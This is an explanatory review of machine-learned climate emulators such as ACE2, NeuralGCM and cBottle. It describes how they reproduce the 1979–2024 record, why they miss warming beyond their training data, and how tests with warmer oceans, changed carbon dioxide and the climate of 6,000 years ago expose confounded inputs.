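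A model that forecasts well at one range may not do so at a longer one. ECMWF's main learned ensemble, which has finer detail than AIFS-SUBS, is designed for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. It developed strong biases when Schloer and colleagues ran it for longer.

Forecasters can also keep correcting their models as the climate changes. The operational version of WeatherNext 3 trained on data up to 30 June 2026, and Schloer and colleagues wanted recent years in their training data partly because the climate is changing. MicroDuet's developers retrain its corrections every day. However, a model that projects the climate of 2050 has to work without data from the years between now and then.

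## Simulations of 1979 to 2024 checked against the record

A learned model that takes six-hour steps needs 40 of them for a ten-day forecast and about 67,000 to simulate the years 1979 to 2024. Researchers can compare the simulation's averages, trends and variability with the record straight away, but this is a limited test because the models were trained on the same record.

### From forecast model to climate simulator

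*Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (Singh, Brunstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts ArchesWeather, a network for forecasts up to ten days ahead, to simulate climate. The original network predicts each day's weather from that of the previous two days. Singh and colleagues added monthly averages of observed sea surface temperature and sea ice to its inputs, retrained it on daily averages from ERA5 and ran it from 1 October 1978 for about 16,500 one-day steps. The simulations remained stable. On one specialised chip, each took 3.5 hours with ArchesWeather and nine hours with ArchesWeatherGen, a version that adds random variations to produce an ensemble.

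The ocean inputs were essential. Singh and colleagues also trained ArchesWeatherGen without them, so it had to predict sea temperatures itself, a day at a time. This version drifted for a long time before settling into a climate with a strong temperature bias. It didn't warm over the decades or produce the two-to-seven-year El Niño cycle. Its monsoon winds over South Asia were still realistic after 36 years, so it had learned much of the atmosphere's fast behaviour, but it hadn't learned the slow changes in the ocean.

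Long runs also need protection against accumulating errors. ArchesWeather combines four separately trained networks. For a ten-day forecast, it runs each one on its own and averages the results at the end. Over decades, Singh and colleagues got smaller biases by averaging after every step, probably because the networks' errors partly cancel before they build up. They also had the networks predict the next day's weather directly, because earlier versions that predicted the change from one day to the next had been unstable. But in unfamiliar conditions, a network that predicts the weather directly tends to predict something close to the average of its training data, which may weaken its response to a warmer ocean.

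Some errors are easier to correct because they break a simple physical rule. Surface pressure measures the weight of the air above, so a steady drift in its global average means a model is creating or destroying air. A gain of 0.001 hectopascals per six-hour step would add 67 hectopascals by 2024, about 7% of the atmosphere. NeuralGCM's developers supply a correction that holds this average fixed. With it, all ten of Pallotta and colleagues' runs of the original NeuralGCM stayed stable, unlike the runs of later versions that also simulate rain.

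*AIMIP Phase 1* describes a version of NeuralGCM that calculates the difference between precipitation and evaporation from the equations of motion and estimates evaporation with a neural network. If evaporation has to exceed precipitation by 3 mm but the network estimates only 2 mm of evaporation, precipitation would be −1 mm, which is impossible. The model therefore raises evaporation to 3 mm and sets precipitation to zero.

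### ACE2

Most early studies of learned climate simulators examined ACE2 or NeuralGCM. ACE2 divides the atmosphere into eight layers on a grid with cells about 110 km wide, and was trained to minimise its error over a single six-hour step. During a simulation, the program replaces the network's predicted surface temperature with the observed value in cells that are mostly ocean, but keeps its predictions for land.

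Pallotta and colleagues ran ACE2 ten times with historical sea temperatures and applied tests that modelling centres routinely use on CMIP models. Every run remained stable. Errors in average temperatures and winds were comparable to those of CMIP6 models. ACE2's map of average rainfall had a correlation of 0.93 with observations, compared with 0.63 for a version of NeuralGCM, but ACE2 produced too much rain in the main tropical rain bands and exaggerated the yearly swings in rainfall. ACE2 had trained on most of the simulated years, and Pallotta and colleagues don't present the comparison as a test of extrapolation.

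Long-term trends are a harder test because training doesn't score them directly. The land warmed by nearly 1°C between 1981 and 2014, or about 0.00002°C per six-hour step. In training, the starting state already reflects the warming so far, so a network can predict the next six hours very well without learning what keeps later years warmer.

Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2*, ran ACE2 and NeuralGCM 37 times each and compared their trends for 1981 to 2014 with ERA5. Both models reproduced the rapid warming of the Arctic, probably helped by the observed sea ice in their inputs. Both also matched ERA5 better than physics-based models did high in the tropical atmosphere, where physics-based models warm almost twice as fast as ERA5. ACE2 best matched how warming varies with height over the northern mid-latitudes, which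 is surprising because NeuralGCM, unlike ACE2, solves the equations of motion.

Both learned models did less well on changes that matter to people. They underestimated the rise in the hottest temperature of the year in the US Southwest, and neither reproduced the drying there, which physics-based models also miss. Rucker and colleagues suggest that the learned models' lack of a proper land surface may explain some of the errors in extreme heat.

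### Independent snapshots and learned oceans

cBottle, from the chip maker NVIDIA, avoids accumulating errors by not taking steps at all. It is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic picture, as many image generators do. Given the sea temperatures for a date, cBottle generates a plausible global weather map. Each map is independent of the one before, so the simulation can't drift or crash, however long it is.

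Independence creates a different problem. Real weather persists, so a cold spell can make a whole month cold. The version of cBottle in AIMIP produces eight maps a day, or about 240 a month. If they are independent, their random differences almost cancel, and the monthly average varies about 15 times less than a single map (the square root of 240). NVIDIA therefore links the noise for successive maps:

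xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + √(1 − φ²) εₜ

Here x is the noise that the network turns into a map, ε is fresh noise, and φ is about 0.92, so the correlation between the noise for two maps halves with every 24 hours between them. If the weather followed the noise, monthly averages would still vary about a third as much as single maps. But *AIMIP Phase 1* cautions that linking the noise isn't expected to produce correct atmospheric motion. The maps change smoothly, but no rule requires a storm to move where the winds would carry it. The amount of monthly variability also depends on the 24-hour setting, which NVIDIA chose.

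Other groups have tried to simulate the ocean as well. DLESyM, from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, has one network for the atmosphere and another, with longer time steps, for sea surface temperature, so it can run without outside information about the ocean. A version of ACE2 includes a slab ocean, a simple layer of water that warms and cools as heat enters and leaves it. Ai2 has also built a coupled model called SamudrACE. Coupled runs lack much of the information that a prescribed ocean provides. El Niño, for instance, has to arise from the interaction between the ocean and the atmosphere, and errors in one can feed into the other. AIMIP hasn't yet tested coupled runs. DLESyM's developers replaced its ocean network with observed temperatures for the first round, but later rounds may include coupled runs.

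### The AIMIP experiment

The first phase of AIMIP has eight entries from six groups. Each entry consists of five prescribed-ocean runs from October 1978 to December 2024. The groups could train their models only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, which left 2015 to 2024 as an out-of-sample test. DLESyM is a partial exception because its training data ran to June 2016. For comparison, *AIMIP Phase 1* includes one simulation ending in 2014 by CM4, an American physics-based model.

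The organisers didn't allow carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration rises every year, so a network can use it to identify the year. In 1997, for example, when a very strong El Niño developed, the concentration was about 363 parts per million. A network might learn to associate that value with the year's unusual weather, although the carbon dioxide didn't cause the El Niño. Such associations would help it match the training years but not the years after 2014, when concentrations were higher than any in the training data.

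Withholding carbon dioxide from a model doesn't remove the human influence, because the sea temperatures also rise. A referee of *AIMIP Phase 1* called this a "back-door" in October 2026. In the referee's experience, learned models work just as well with such an indirect signal as with carbon dioxide itself, as long as the sea and the atmosphere change together. A network may therefore learn to attribute all the effects of greenhouse gases to the warmer sea.

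Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, calculated how far the average land temperature in the AIMIP models was from ERA5:

| Model | Group | How it simulates the weather | Error, 1979–2014 | Error, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Google Research | Equations of motion plus a network | +0.07°C | −0.08°C |
| ArchesWeather | ArchesWeather | One-day steps | +0.14°C | −0.07°C |
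| ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather | One-day steps with random variations | +0.16°C | −0.18°C |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Six-hour steps | −0.19°C | −0.40°C |
| ACE2.1 | Ai2 | Six-hour steps | +0.09°C | −0.60°C |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Separate snapshots | +0.09°C | −0.65°C |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | One-month steps | −0.47°C | −1.15°C |

The eighth entry is NeuralGCM with coarser output. ACE2.1 is a version of ACE2 that Ai2 retrained without carbon dioxide. All the models became colder relative to ERA5 after 2014, so they missed some of the warming. The shift ranged from 0.15°C to more than 0.7°C.

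### Averages, El Niño and daily weather

The learned models reproduced the average climate well despite having very different designs, so a good average climate no longer distinguishes one approach from another. Most had smaller errors than CM4 for many variables, and *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that the best had roughly half CM4's error in fields such as near-surface temperature. The comparison favours the learned models because they were trained on ERA5, while CM4 wasn't tuned to it.

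*AIMIP Phase 1* tested the models' response to El Niño by measuring how much temperature, rainfall and other variables change at each place when the central tropical Pacific warms by one degree. Most of the learned models had slightly smaller errors than CM4. This is good evidence that they have learned how the atmosphere responds to a familiar pattern of sea temperatures. It doesn't show that they can produce an El Niño, because the ocean data they were given already contained the timing and strength of each event.

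For most variables other than rainfall, the learned models usually varied too little from day to day. Their daily departures from the monthly average were typically 2% to 10% too small, while CM4's were often too large. These figures come from a single year, 1979. Part of the shortfall over the oceans may arise because the models were given monthly sea temperatures, which leave out daily changes. Most of the models that simulate rainfall made its daily variations too large in wet regions.

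ArchesWeatherGen, the generative version of ArchesWeather, had the most realistic variability for most variables. The original was trained to minimise squared error, which rewards blurred predictions. Singh and colleagues found that its simulations clearly lacked the most humid air in ERA5, whereas ArchesWeatherGen reproduced it much better. But ArchesWeatherGen wasn't more reliable in every respect. One of its five simulations matched the main pattern of northern air-pressure variations with a correlation of 0.93, but another had a correlation of only 0.59.

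### Too little variability, or too much

Landsberg and colleagues made a broader comparison of five learned models from AIMIP and five physics-based models, using simulations of 1979 to 2014. They left cBottle and MD-1.5 out of the main analysis because both varied far too little. They estimated internal variability from the monthly differences between simulations by the same model. Over land, temperatures typically differed by about 1.5°C in the learned models and 1.7°C in the physics-based ones. The learned models also differed from each other much less than the physics-based models did, probably because they had all learned the seasonal cycle from ERA5.

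The learned models also had milder extremes. Their threshold for the hottest 1% of months over land was more than 1°C lower than in the physics-based models. Most of this difference came from a weaker seasonal cycle rather than weaker random weather. In the tropical Pacific, however, the learned models had larger extremes of moisture.

These comparisons don't show which kind of model is right. Landsberg and colleagues therefore pooled all the monthly values that each kind of model simulated at a place, ranked them and divided them into ten equal groups. If the simulated range is realistic, a tenth of the ERA5 months should fall into each group. For temperature, too many ERA5 months fell into the learned models' highest and lowest groups, so the simulated range was too narrow. The physics-based models had a larger error in the opposite direction, with too many ERA5 months in the middle groups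 because the simulated range was too wide. Some of that extra width comes from pooling models that disagree, although Landsberg and colleagues first removed constant errors such as that of MIROC6, which was 2.8°C too warm over land on average.

The ranking changes with the timescale. For land temperatures averaged over 12 months, the learned models' range was too narrow across most of the world's land, while the physics-based models showed no significant global error. This is a reason to prefer the physics-based ensemble for estimating the chance of an unusually hot year, even though the learned models have smaller average errors.

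### Land warming with and without carbon dioxide

*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, published by Ian Baxter and colleagues in November 2026, focuses on trends. Land warms faster than the ocean in almost every climate model, so a model given observed sea temperatures should reproduce the warming over land. In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96°C from 1981 to 2014. The trends in physics-based simulations ranged from 0.63 to 1.06°C, excluding the top and bottom 5%. Those in the AIMIP simulations ranged from −0.28 to 1.18°C.

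MD-1.5, which cooled slightly, accounts for the bottom of that range. Without it, the range is still 0.26 to 1.24°C, more than twice as wide as for the physics-based models. All the NeuralGCM simulations followed ERA5 closely, ACE2.1 hardly warmed, and the other models fell between these cases. ACE2.1 probably failed to warm because it doesn't receive carbon dioxide as an input, since the published ACE2, which does, reproduces the warming.

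Baxter and colleagues tested how ACE2 uses carbon dioxide. They ran it 37 times with observed sea temperatures and rising carbon dioxide, then 37 times with the same sea temperatures but constant carbon dioxide. In the runs with constant carbon dioxide, the land stopped warming and the warming high in the tropical atmosphere almost disappeared. The high tropical warming was one of the trends that ACE2 had reproduced better than physics-based models.

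In physics-based models, most of the land warming comes through the ocean, whereas in ACE2 nearly all of it depends on carbon dioxide. When modellers hold all outside forcings at pre-industrial levels but let sea temperatures follow the record, the average land warming in the physics-based models falls only from 0.90 to 0.60°C. Warmer seas heat and moisten the air, and winds carry some of that heat over land.

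It is hard to distinguish these explanations using the historical record, because the sea temperature and the carbon dioxide concentration rose together. Suppose the oceans warmed by the same amount again while the concentration stayed constant. By simple proportion, the land would warm by another 0.6°C in the physics-based models and hardly at all in ACE2. It would warm by nearly 1°C in an AIMIP model that matched the record, because the sea temperature is the only input that can account for the past trend in that model. All three kinds of model would have looked similar in a comparison with ERA5.

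The result may partly reflect unfamiliar inputs, because the test combines recent sea temperatures with a much lower carbon dioxide concentration, a combination absent from ACE2's training data. But separating the effects of different causes is one of the main uses of a climate model, and modellers can't rely on ACE2 for that if it works only when all its inputs change as they did in the past. The problem doesn't affect every trend equally. With carbon dioxide fixed, ACE2 kept 31% of one measure of its trend in summer winds over Europe, the same share that physics-based models kept without changes in forcing.

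### When the record is also the training data

Matching the record from 1979 to 2014 shows that a learned model can reproduce its training data over a long simulation, but it doesn't show how the model does so. Baxter and colleagues give several examples in which a model appears right for the wrong reason.

The clearest example is the winds high above the equator, which switch between easterly and westerly roughly every 14 months. The atmosphere generates this cycle itself, and sea temperatures don't set its timing. Yet the correlation between cBottle's winds and the observed winds was 0.98 from 1980 to 2014, then −0.1 from 2015 to 2024. cBottle has no memory of its previous maps, so it can't have simulated the cycle. It had apparently learned which winds went with each pattern of sea temperatures in the training years, and so could infer the date from those patterns even though carbon dioxide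 levels were withheld.

cBottle's land temperatures were a different case. Their year-to-year changes followed ERA5 at least as well after 2014 as before, because the ocean really does influence them. But the simulated land became much too cold on average. A model can therefore have learned a real relationship for one variable, or for one timescale, and memorised another.

In most of the AIMIP models, as in ERA5, the stratosphere (the layer above the weather) also cooled. Rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss caused much of the real cooling, but the models received neither as an input. The simulated cooling must therefore depend on something else, probably the warming sea. If ozone recovers while the sea continues to warm, the models could predict the wrong stratospheric temperatures.

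The two ArchesWeather models also got a trend partly right by accident. Singh and colleagues report that ArchesWeatherGen's global warming from 1979 to 2024 was close to ERA5's. Baxter and colleagues found that land temperatures in both models jumped abruptly between 1981 and 1994, in a different year in each simulation. The jumps began in the stratosphere. When Baxter and colleagues allowed for them, the ratio of land to ocean warming was 34% lower in ArchesWeather and 19% lower in ArchesWeatherGen. Fitting a straight line to the simulated temperatures would hide this, because a sudden jump early in the record would look like gradual warming.

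Failures are easier to interpret. Summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe changed in a wave-like pattern between 1981 and 2014, and this trend is in the ERA5 data that the models trained on. Every learned simulation and every physics-based one underestimated the trend, as measured by Baxter and colleagues' main index. Chance probably can't explain this, because at least a few of so many simulations should then have shown a trend as strong as ERA5's. A model can evidently fail to reproduce a trend that is in its training data.

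A model can differ from ERA5 without being wrong. In ERA5, the air a kilometre or two above the tropical oceans became drier until the 1990s and then moister, but other reanalyses differ, and the early drying may come from changes in the observations. A learned model that reproduced this early drying would score well but might be wrong. ERA5's rainfall trends are also uncertain, so *AIMIP Phase 1* doesn't treat CM4's failure to match them as a clear error.

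The years from 2015 to 2024 are better evidence because most of the models weren't trained on them. NeuralGCM did well in this period, and its equations of motion give a physical reason for warmth to spread from the sea to the land. But ten years is a short time for measuring a trend, and the models were given observed sea temperatures, which already reflect much of the warming. The test can identify models that fall behind the observed warming almost at once, such as ACE2.1 and cBottle, but it can't show that NeuralGCM would work in a much warmer climate.

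Henn suggests that models which miss the warming may still be useful for studying climate risks within their training period. They are fast enough to generate thousands of versions of the recent past, including rare events that could have happened but didn't. Memorising the record would be a serious fault in this use, because the simulations need to include weather that isn't in it. The narrow range of temperatures that Landsberg and colleagues found is also a problem, because a very large ensemble makes the estimated chance of extreme heat precise but not necessarily correct.

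## Experiments in climates the models were not trained on

A data-driven model can match the recorded climate without representing the causes of its changes. Modellers therefore also test these models in artificial climates, by warming the oceans, adding carbon dioxide or changing the seasons, and compare the response with that of a physics-based model.

### Oceans 2 and 4°C warmer

The groups in AIMIP repeated their simulations of 1979 to 2024 with the whole ocean surface 2°C warmer, then 4°C warmer. Climate scientists already used this experiment to study cloud feedback in physics-based models. The results can't be checked against observations, because the real oceans won't warm evenly and the sea ice won't stay the same as they warm. Singh and colleagues call the conditions physically unrealistic.

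Physics-based models serve as the reference because some of their responses have a well-understood cause. The clearest example is that land warms more than the sea. Air rising over a warmer ocean carries more vapour, which releases more heat when it condenses, so the air several kilometres up warms more than the surface. Winds spread this warmth over the continents. Below the clouds, rising air cools by about 10°C per kilometre in any climate, so the ground warms roughly as much as the air at the base of the clouds. Clouds form higher over dry land than over the sea, where the air has warmed more, so the land surface warms more than the sea surface.

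In the CMIP6 models that Singh and colleagues cite, warming the oceans by 4°C raises the global air temperature by 4.48°C on average. If the air over the sea warms by 4°C, the air over land must warm by about 5.7°C.

Physics-based models are a much less reliable reference for clouds, because they disagree about how much sunlight clouds will reflect in a warmer climate. A learned model could therefore be right when it differs from a physics-based one on reflected sunlight, but it is almost certainly wrong if it predicts that the continents will cool when the oceans warm.

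*AIMIP Phase 1* compares the learned models with the physics-based CM4. Maps of sea temperature have gaps where there is land, and the last column shows what each group put there:

| Model | Air over the sea | Land | Values in the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Warmed about as much as the sea | Warmed more than the sea | The model's own land values |
| DLESyM | Warmed about as much as the sea | Warmed more than the sea | Estimates from the oceans on either side, warmed with them |
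| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Warmed | Warmed, but without the extra land warming | An average, not warmed |
| ACE2.1 | Warmed too little | Cooled | The model's own land values |
| cBottle-1.3 | Warmed too little | Cooled | 17°C everywhere, not warmed |
| MD-1.5 | Warmed too little | Cooled | An average, not warmed |

NeuralGCM-HRD did better than an earlier NeuralGCM, which Han and colleagues reported drifted back towards present temperatures in this experiment. The three models that cooled the land had also fallen furthest behind the observed warming after 2014, so testing models on ten years of ordinary data was useful for spotting this problem early. But good results in those years weren't enough, since the ArchesWeather models had smaller errors than DLESyM from 2015 to 2024 and still missed the extra warming over land.

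The models did better on other responses. In most of those that simulate rain, it increased in the tropical rain bands, as it does in CM4. In ArchesWeatherGen, the humidity a few kilometres up rose by 6.1% per degree of warming, close to the 7% that basic physics predicts, and the southern jet stream moved towards the pole as expected.

### Temperature, rain and radiation

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, ran a similar experiment, simulating ten years with oceans 2°C warmer. They used earlier public versions of three learned models and compared them with AM4, the atmospheric part of CM4. The version of ACE2 they used takes carbon dioxide as an input, and they held it at about 370 parts per million.

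| Response to oceans 2°C warmer | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Warms more than the sea | Warms more than the sea | Warms in some places, cools in others | Warms too little |
| Air high above the tropics | Warms much more than the surface | Warms much more than the surface | Warms about as much as the surface | Warms about as much as the surface |
| Rain on the wettest day in 1,000, tropics | +4.6% per °C | +3.8% per °C | +3.1% per °C | +4.5% per °C |
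| Planet's energy balance | Loses energy | No output | Loses less energy than AM4 | Gains energy |

All the models predicted that total rainfall would increase by about 3% per degree. ACE2 and NeuralGCM also reproduced the usual pattern in which wet regions become wetter and dry regions drier. Zhang and Merlis found this surprising and suggest that today's weather already contains the necessary relationships. Warm air holds more vapour than cool air, and heavy tropical rain begins once a column of air contains enough vapour to make a layer of water about 50 mm deep. A network can learn both relationships from ERA5.

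However, the rainfall totals are partly right because errors cancel. In a warmer climate, a column of air should hold more vapour before heavy rain begins. This threshold rose by about 10 mm in NeuralGCM, similar to AM4, but in the other learned models it rose too little, which produces too much rain. All three learned models also underestimated how much harder it rains from the moistest air. These errors may not cancel at other levels of warming.

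cBottle's energy balance is the most serious failure. When its oceans warmed, the simulated planet absorbed so much more sunlight that it gained energy overall. In the energy-balance equation, this means that λ is negative. If the ocean temperatures could respond, each degree of warming would cause still more warming, without limit. Yet cBottle gave a stable response when Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of ocean. El Niño warms the ocean in patches, so the training data contain similar cases, but they contain nothing like an ocean that is 2°C warmer everywhere.

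NeuralGCM had the most realistic temperatures, which Zhang and Merlis attribute to its equations of motion, since these keep winds and temperatures consistent. But it became unstable when they gave it the sea temperatures they had used for ACE2, plus 2°C, so they switched to an average from more recent years. The version with rainfall also drifted and eventually failed on NVIDIA processors, so they had to run it on Google's own chips.

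### Why the networks fail

The simplest explanation is how the gaps over land are filled. If they are filled with a constant value, the network's input has an ocean 4°C warmer beside an unchanged continent, a contrast that never occurs in the training data. DLESyM's developers warmed the values over land as well, which may have helped the model warm the continents for a reason that has little to do with physics. But *AIMIP Phase 1* concludes that the gaps don't explain all the results, since ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM-HRD both use their own land values, yet one cooled the land and the other warmed it correctly.

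Gavin Schmidt attributes the problem to the persistence that emulators learn from ERA5. This can't be the whole explanation either. Let T be the warming of the air over land and S the warming it should eventually reach. If the network closes a fraction r of the gap at each step, but also pulls the temperature back towards its training climate by a fraction m, then

T(next) = T + r(S − T) − mT

With strong persistence, r might be only 0.01. If m is zero, the air reaches 98% of the correct warming after 400 six-hour steps, or 100 days, which is a small part of the 46-year AIMIP simulations. Persistence alone would therefore only delay the warming. But if m is also 0.01, the air never warms by more than half of S. Singh and colleagues suspect a pull of this kind in ArchesWeather. Persistence cannot explain cBottle's results, because cBottle generates each map without using the previous one.

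A network may also have learned rules that work only in particular places. *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models* (Höver, Klöwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping the Earth's north and south, swapping its east and west, or moving everything halfway round the globe, and adjusting the physics to match. The correct forecast is then the original one, flipped or moved in the same way. Both data-driven and hybrid models failed and produced unphysical weather. This weakens the hope that a network can predict the climate of a warmer Britain from what it has learned about Spain. However, global warming won't move the continents, so the test is stricter than a climate projection requires.

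Another explanation is that some inputs always changed together in training. Suppose a network predicts the warming of the land, L, from the warming of the sea, S, and a measure of the rise in carbon dioxide, C:

L = aS + bC

If C equals S in every training example, the data can't determine a and b separately. The formula fits equally well with a = 1.2 and b = 0 or with a = 0 and b = 1.2. But if the sea warms by 4°C and carbon dioxide stays constant, the first version predicts 4.8°C of land warming and the second predicts none. ACE2 behaves much like the second, as the runs with constant carbon dioxide had already suggested. This ambiguity doesn't explain the behavior of ACE2.1, which had no carbon dioxide input and still cooled the land.

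### Learning the response to carbon dioxide

The historical record contains only one path of rising carbon dioxide, but a physics-based model can simulate many. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, used this to teach an emulator how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. They connected ACE2 to a slab ocean, whose surface temperature Tₛ follows

C dTₛ/dt = F + Q

Here C is the heat capacity of the slab, F is the heat it receives from the atmosphere, and Q is a fixed term for the heat that ocean currents carry. The simulation therefore computes the sea temperature instead of taking it as an input. Sea ice stays fixed, which removes one cause of warming near the poles.

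The training data came from SHiELD, an American physics-based model with the same kind of ocean. Clark and colleagues used 40 simulated years at each of one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide level, and tested ACE2-SOM at three times that level. Its errors in average surface temperature and rainfall were 74% and 70% smaller than those of SHiELD on a coarse 400 km grid. Land warmed more than the sea, and the heaviest rain increased by about 6% per degree of warming, as in the original model. ACE2-SOM can simulate about 1,500 years a day, over 100 times as many as SHiELD on a 100 km grid.

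This is a success, but the 74% makes it look more impressive than it is. Three times the 1997 level lies between two levels in the training data, so the emulator only had to interpolate. The coarse model also has constant errors that cancel out when one climate is subtracted from another. For the pattern of surface warming, ACE2-SOM's error was only 25% smaller than the coarse model's.

ACE2-SOM was less accurate when the carbon dioxide level was changing. Clark and colleagues raised the level by 2% a year for 70 years. The emulator's surface temperature and rainfall stayed close to SHiELD's, but its stratospheric temperature and moisture jumped abruptly in two of those years. It had probably learned a set of stratospheric values for each of the three carbon dioxide levels it was trained on, and switched from one set to another.

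ACE2-SOM failed worse when carbon dioxide was abruptly quadrupled. In SHiELD, the air warmed gradually along with the ocean. In ACE2-SOM, the air changed almost at once to its state in the final, much warmer climate, which violated conservation of energy. The slab ocean still warmed at about the right rate, but only because large errors cancelled. For example, the sea surface gave off 5 to 10 watts per square metre too much infrared radiation, as if it were about 0.9 to 1.7°C warmer than it was.

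Every training example with more carbon dioxide also had a warmer sea, so the network had not separated their effects. Clark and colleagues confirmed this by changing the carbon dioxide level while keeping everything else the same. The radiation the surface emits shouldn't change until the surface warms, but in ACE2-SOM it did. Training on the simulation with gradually rising carbon dioxide didn't help, because carbon dioxide and sea temperature still rose together.

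### Irregular training data

Given the formula for L, one remedy is to include training examples in which S and C vary independently. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes a new version of Ai2's emulator trained on "random-CO2" simulations of this kind. It was also trained on historical simulations and on settled climates at several carbon dioxide levels, and its design conserves total energy. The new version accurately reproduced the physics-based model it emulates with oceans 4°C warmer and after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the two tests in which earlier versions had behaved unphysically.

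Schmidt reports similar ideas from a workshop in late 2026, where some results suggested that nearly random changes in ocean temperature might help emulators separate causes from coincidences. Modelling centres would have to run their physics-based models in unusual ways to produce the data, but he doesn't consider this a serious obstacle.

The new emulator's success is strong evidence that linked inputs caused much of ACE's error, but its developers added energy conservation at the same time, which could explain some of the improvement. Training data with random combinations of sea temperature and carbon dioxide must also come from physics-based models, because such combinations have never occurred in the real world. If a physics-based model's clouds respond wrongly to warming, its emulator will learn the same wrong response.

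### Ten-day forecasts in a warmer world

Weather emulators trained only on the recorded climate have done surprisingly well in one kind of test in a warmer climate. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tests AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on ten-day forecasts from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The simulated year comes from the nextGEMS project and is 2.9°C warmer than before industrialisation and 1.5°C warmer than 2023. The errors in surface air temperature were about as large in 2049 as in 2023. Storms and fronts evidently develop in much the same way in a moderately warmer climate.

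But the forecasts drifted in temperature. In 2049, AIFS's global average fell by 0.04°C a day and Pangu-Weather's by 0.07°C a day, towards the climate of their training data. GraphCast's global average stayed steady, but only because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans. In the colder climate of 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by 0.3°C in ten days.

Short forecasts are an easier test because the starting state already contains the extra warmth. A forecast model only has to retain it for ten days, whereas a climate model has to calculate how much warmth there should be. Losing some of the warmth barely changes the usual scores. If a forecast's typical error is 2.5°C, a separate drift of 0.4°C raises it only to about 2.53°C. If the drift continued at a constant rate, though, AIFS would lose all 1.5°C of warming since 2023 in about five weeks, and Pangu-Weather in about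 three. The simulated 2049 may also have made the test easier for AIFS and GraphCast, because it came from a version of the IFS, and the final stage of their training had used IFS data.

*Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models* (Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack, 2026) later repeated the test with NeuralGCM, GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast, and found larger differences away from the surface. In the warmer climate, GenCast lost nearly all its skill near the poles by the tenth day and became too warm over the southern oceans. AIFS and NeuralGCM drifted least. Skill fell most in the stratosphere and in the lowest layer of air, so a model can score well globally on one variable and still fail seriously elsewhere.

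### The ocean of 6,000 years ago

Past climates can test models on a different kind of change. About 6,000 years ago, the Earth's orbit gave the northern hemisphere stronger summer sunlight, while carbon dioxide was only slightly below its pre-industrial level. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, tested an ocean emulator on this change. They trained the emulator, a network, on about 290 years of a pre-industrial simulation by CESM2, an American physics-based model. It predicts temperature and salinity throughout the ocean one month at a time from the ocean's present state, sunlight, winds and the heat entering the surface. They then gave it the surface conditions from CESM2's simulation of 6,000 years ago.

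The combination of conditions in each region was new to the network, but at most 0.01% of the upper-ocean temperatures and salinities lay outside the range of the training data. In a simulation with doubled carbon dioxide, up to 0.7% did. Subel and Zanna recommend using new combinations of familiar values as an intermediate test, since an emulator that fails it is unlikely to succeed in a much warmer climate.

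They also trained a simpler network that receives only the surface conditions and knows nothing about the ocean's present state. Comparing the two shows how much the emulator gains from simulating the ocean:

| Change between the two climates | Emulator's correlation with CESM2 | Simpler network's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal temperature range, upper 500 m of the Pacific | 0.87 | 0.27 |
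| Size of temperature fluctuations, upper 200 m | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Average temperature, upper 1,000 m of the tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Average temperature, upper 150 m of the Atlantic | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average temperature worldwide, 200 to 1,000 m deep | 0.01 | – |

The emulator clearly learned something about how the ocean carries seasonal changes downwards. For average temperatures near the surface, it matched the pattern no better than the simpler network but came closer to the right size and depth. Its responses were still too weak, at about two-thirds of the correct strength in the Pacific and one-third in the Indian Ocean.

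Deeper down, the emulator missed the slow cooling that CESM2 simulated. Longer runs wouldn't have fixed this, because the emulator's response had stopped improving after about 75 years. Subel and Zanna didn't assess the response below 1,000 metres, where long-term trends remain an unsolved problem for ocean emulators. This is a major gap for climate projections, because the deep ocean affects how quickly the surface warms.

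Versions of the emulator with smaller errors in ordinary tests also didn't reliably respond better to the new climate. Developers who choose the version with the lowest error may therefore discard one that handles a new climate better.

The target throughout was CESM2's output, not evidence from sediments, and CESM2 also calculated the heat entering the ocean. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can imitate a simulated ocean under new conditions. The ancient-climate tests in ClimateBench v2 are harder, since they check whether a model's climate agrees with evidence left by the real one.

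### Are the emulators climate models?

ACE2-SOM warms when carbon dioxide rises, and the 2026 version of Ai2's emulator also responds correctly to a sudden increase. Schmidt's criticism of such emulators is therefore too broad. He wrote in November 2026 that "none of these emulators are real climate models yet", mainly because they have no sensitivity to carbon dioxide, or to almost any other forcing apart from sea temperature. But both emulators learned how much to warm from a physics-based model. They can simulate that model's climate much faster, but they provide no independent evidence about the real climate sensitivity.

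His point about other forcings is stronger. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which compares several emulators, notes that ACE2 accepts carbon dioxide but no other human influence as a separate input. SamudrACE has an ocean that can change by itself, but it was trained on a simulation with constant pre-industrial forcing, which contains no examples of a response to a change in forcing. Even NeuralGCM, which responded best to warmer oceans in Zhang and Merlis's experiment, didn't output the radiation entering and leaving the planet, so nobody could calculate from those runs how much the model's climate would warm for a given forcing.

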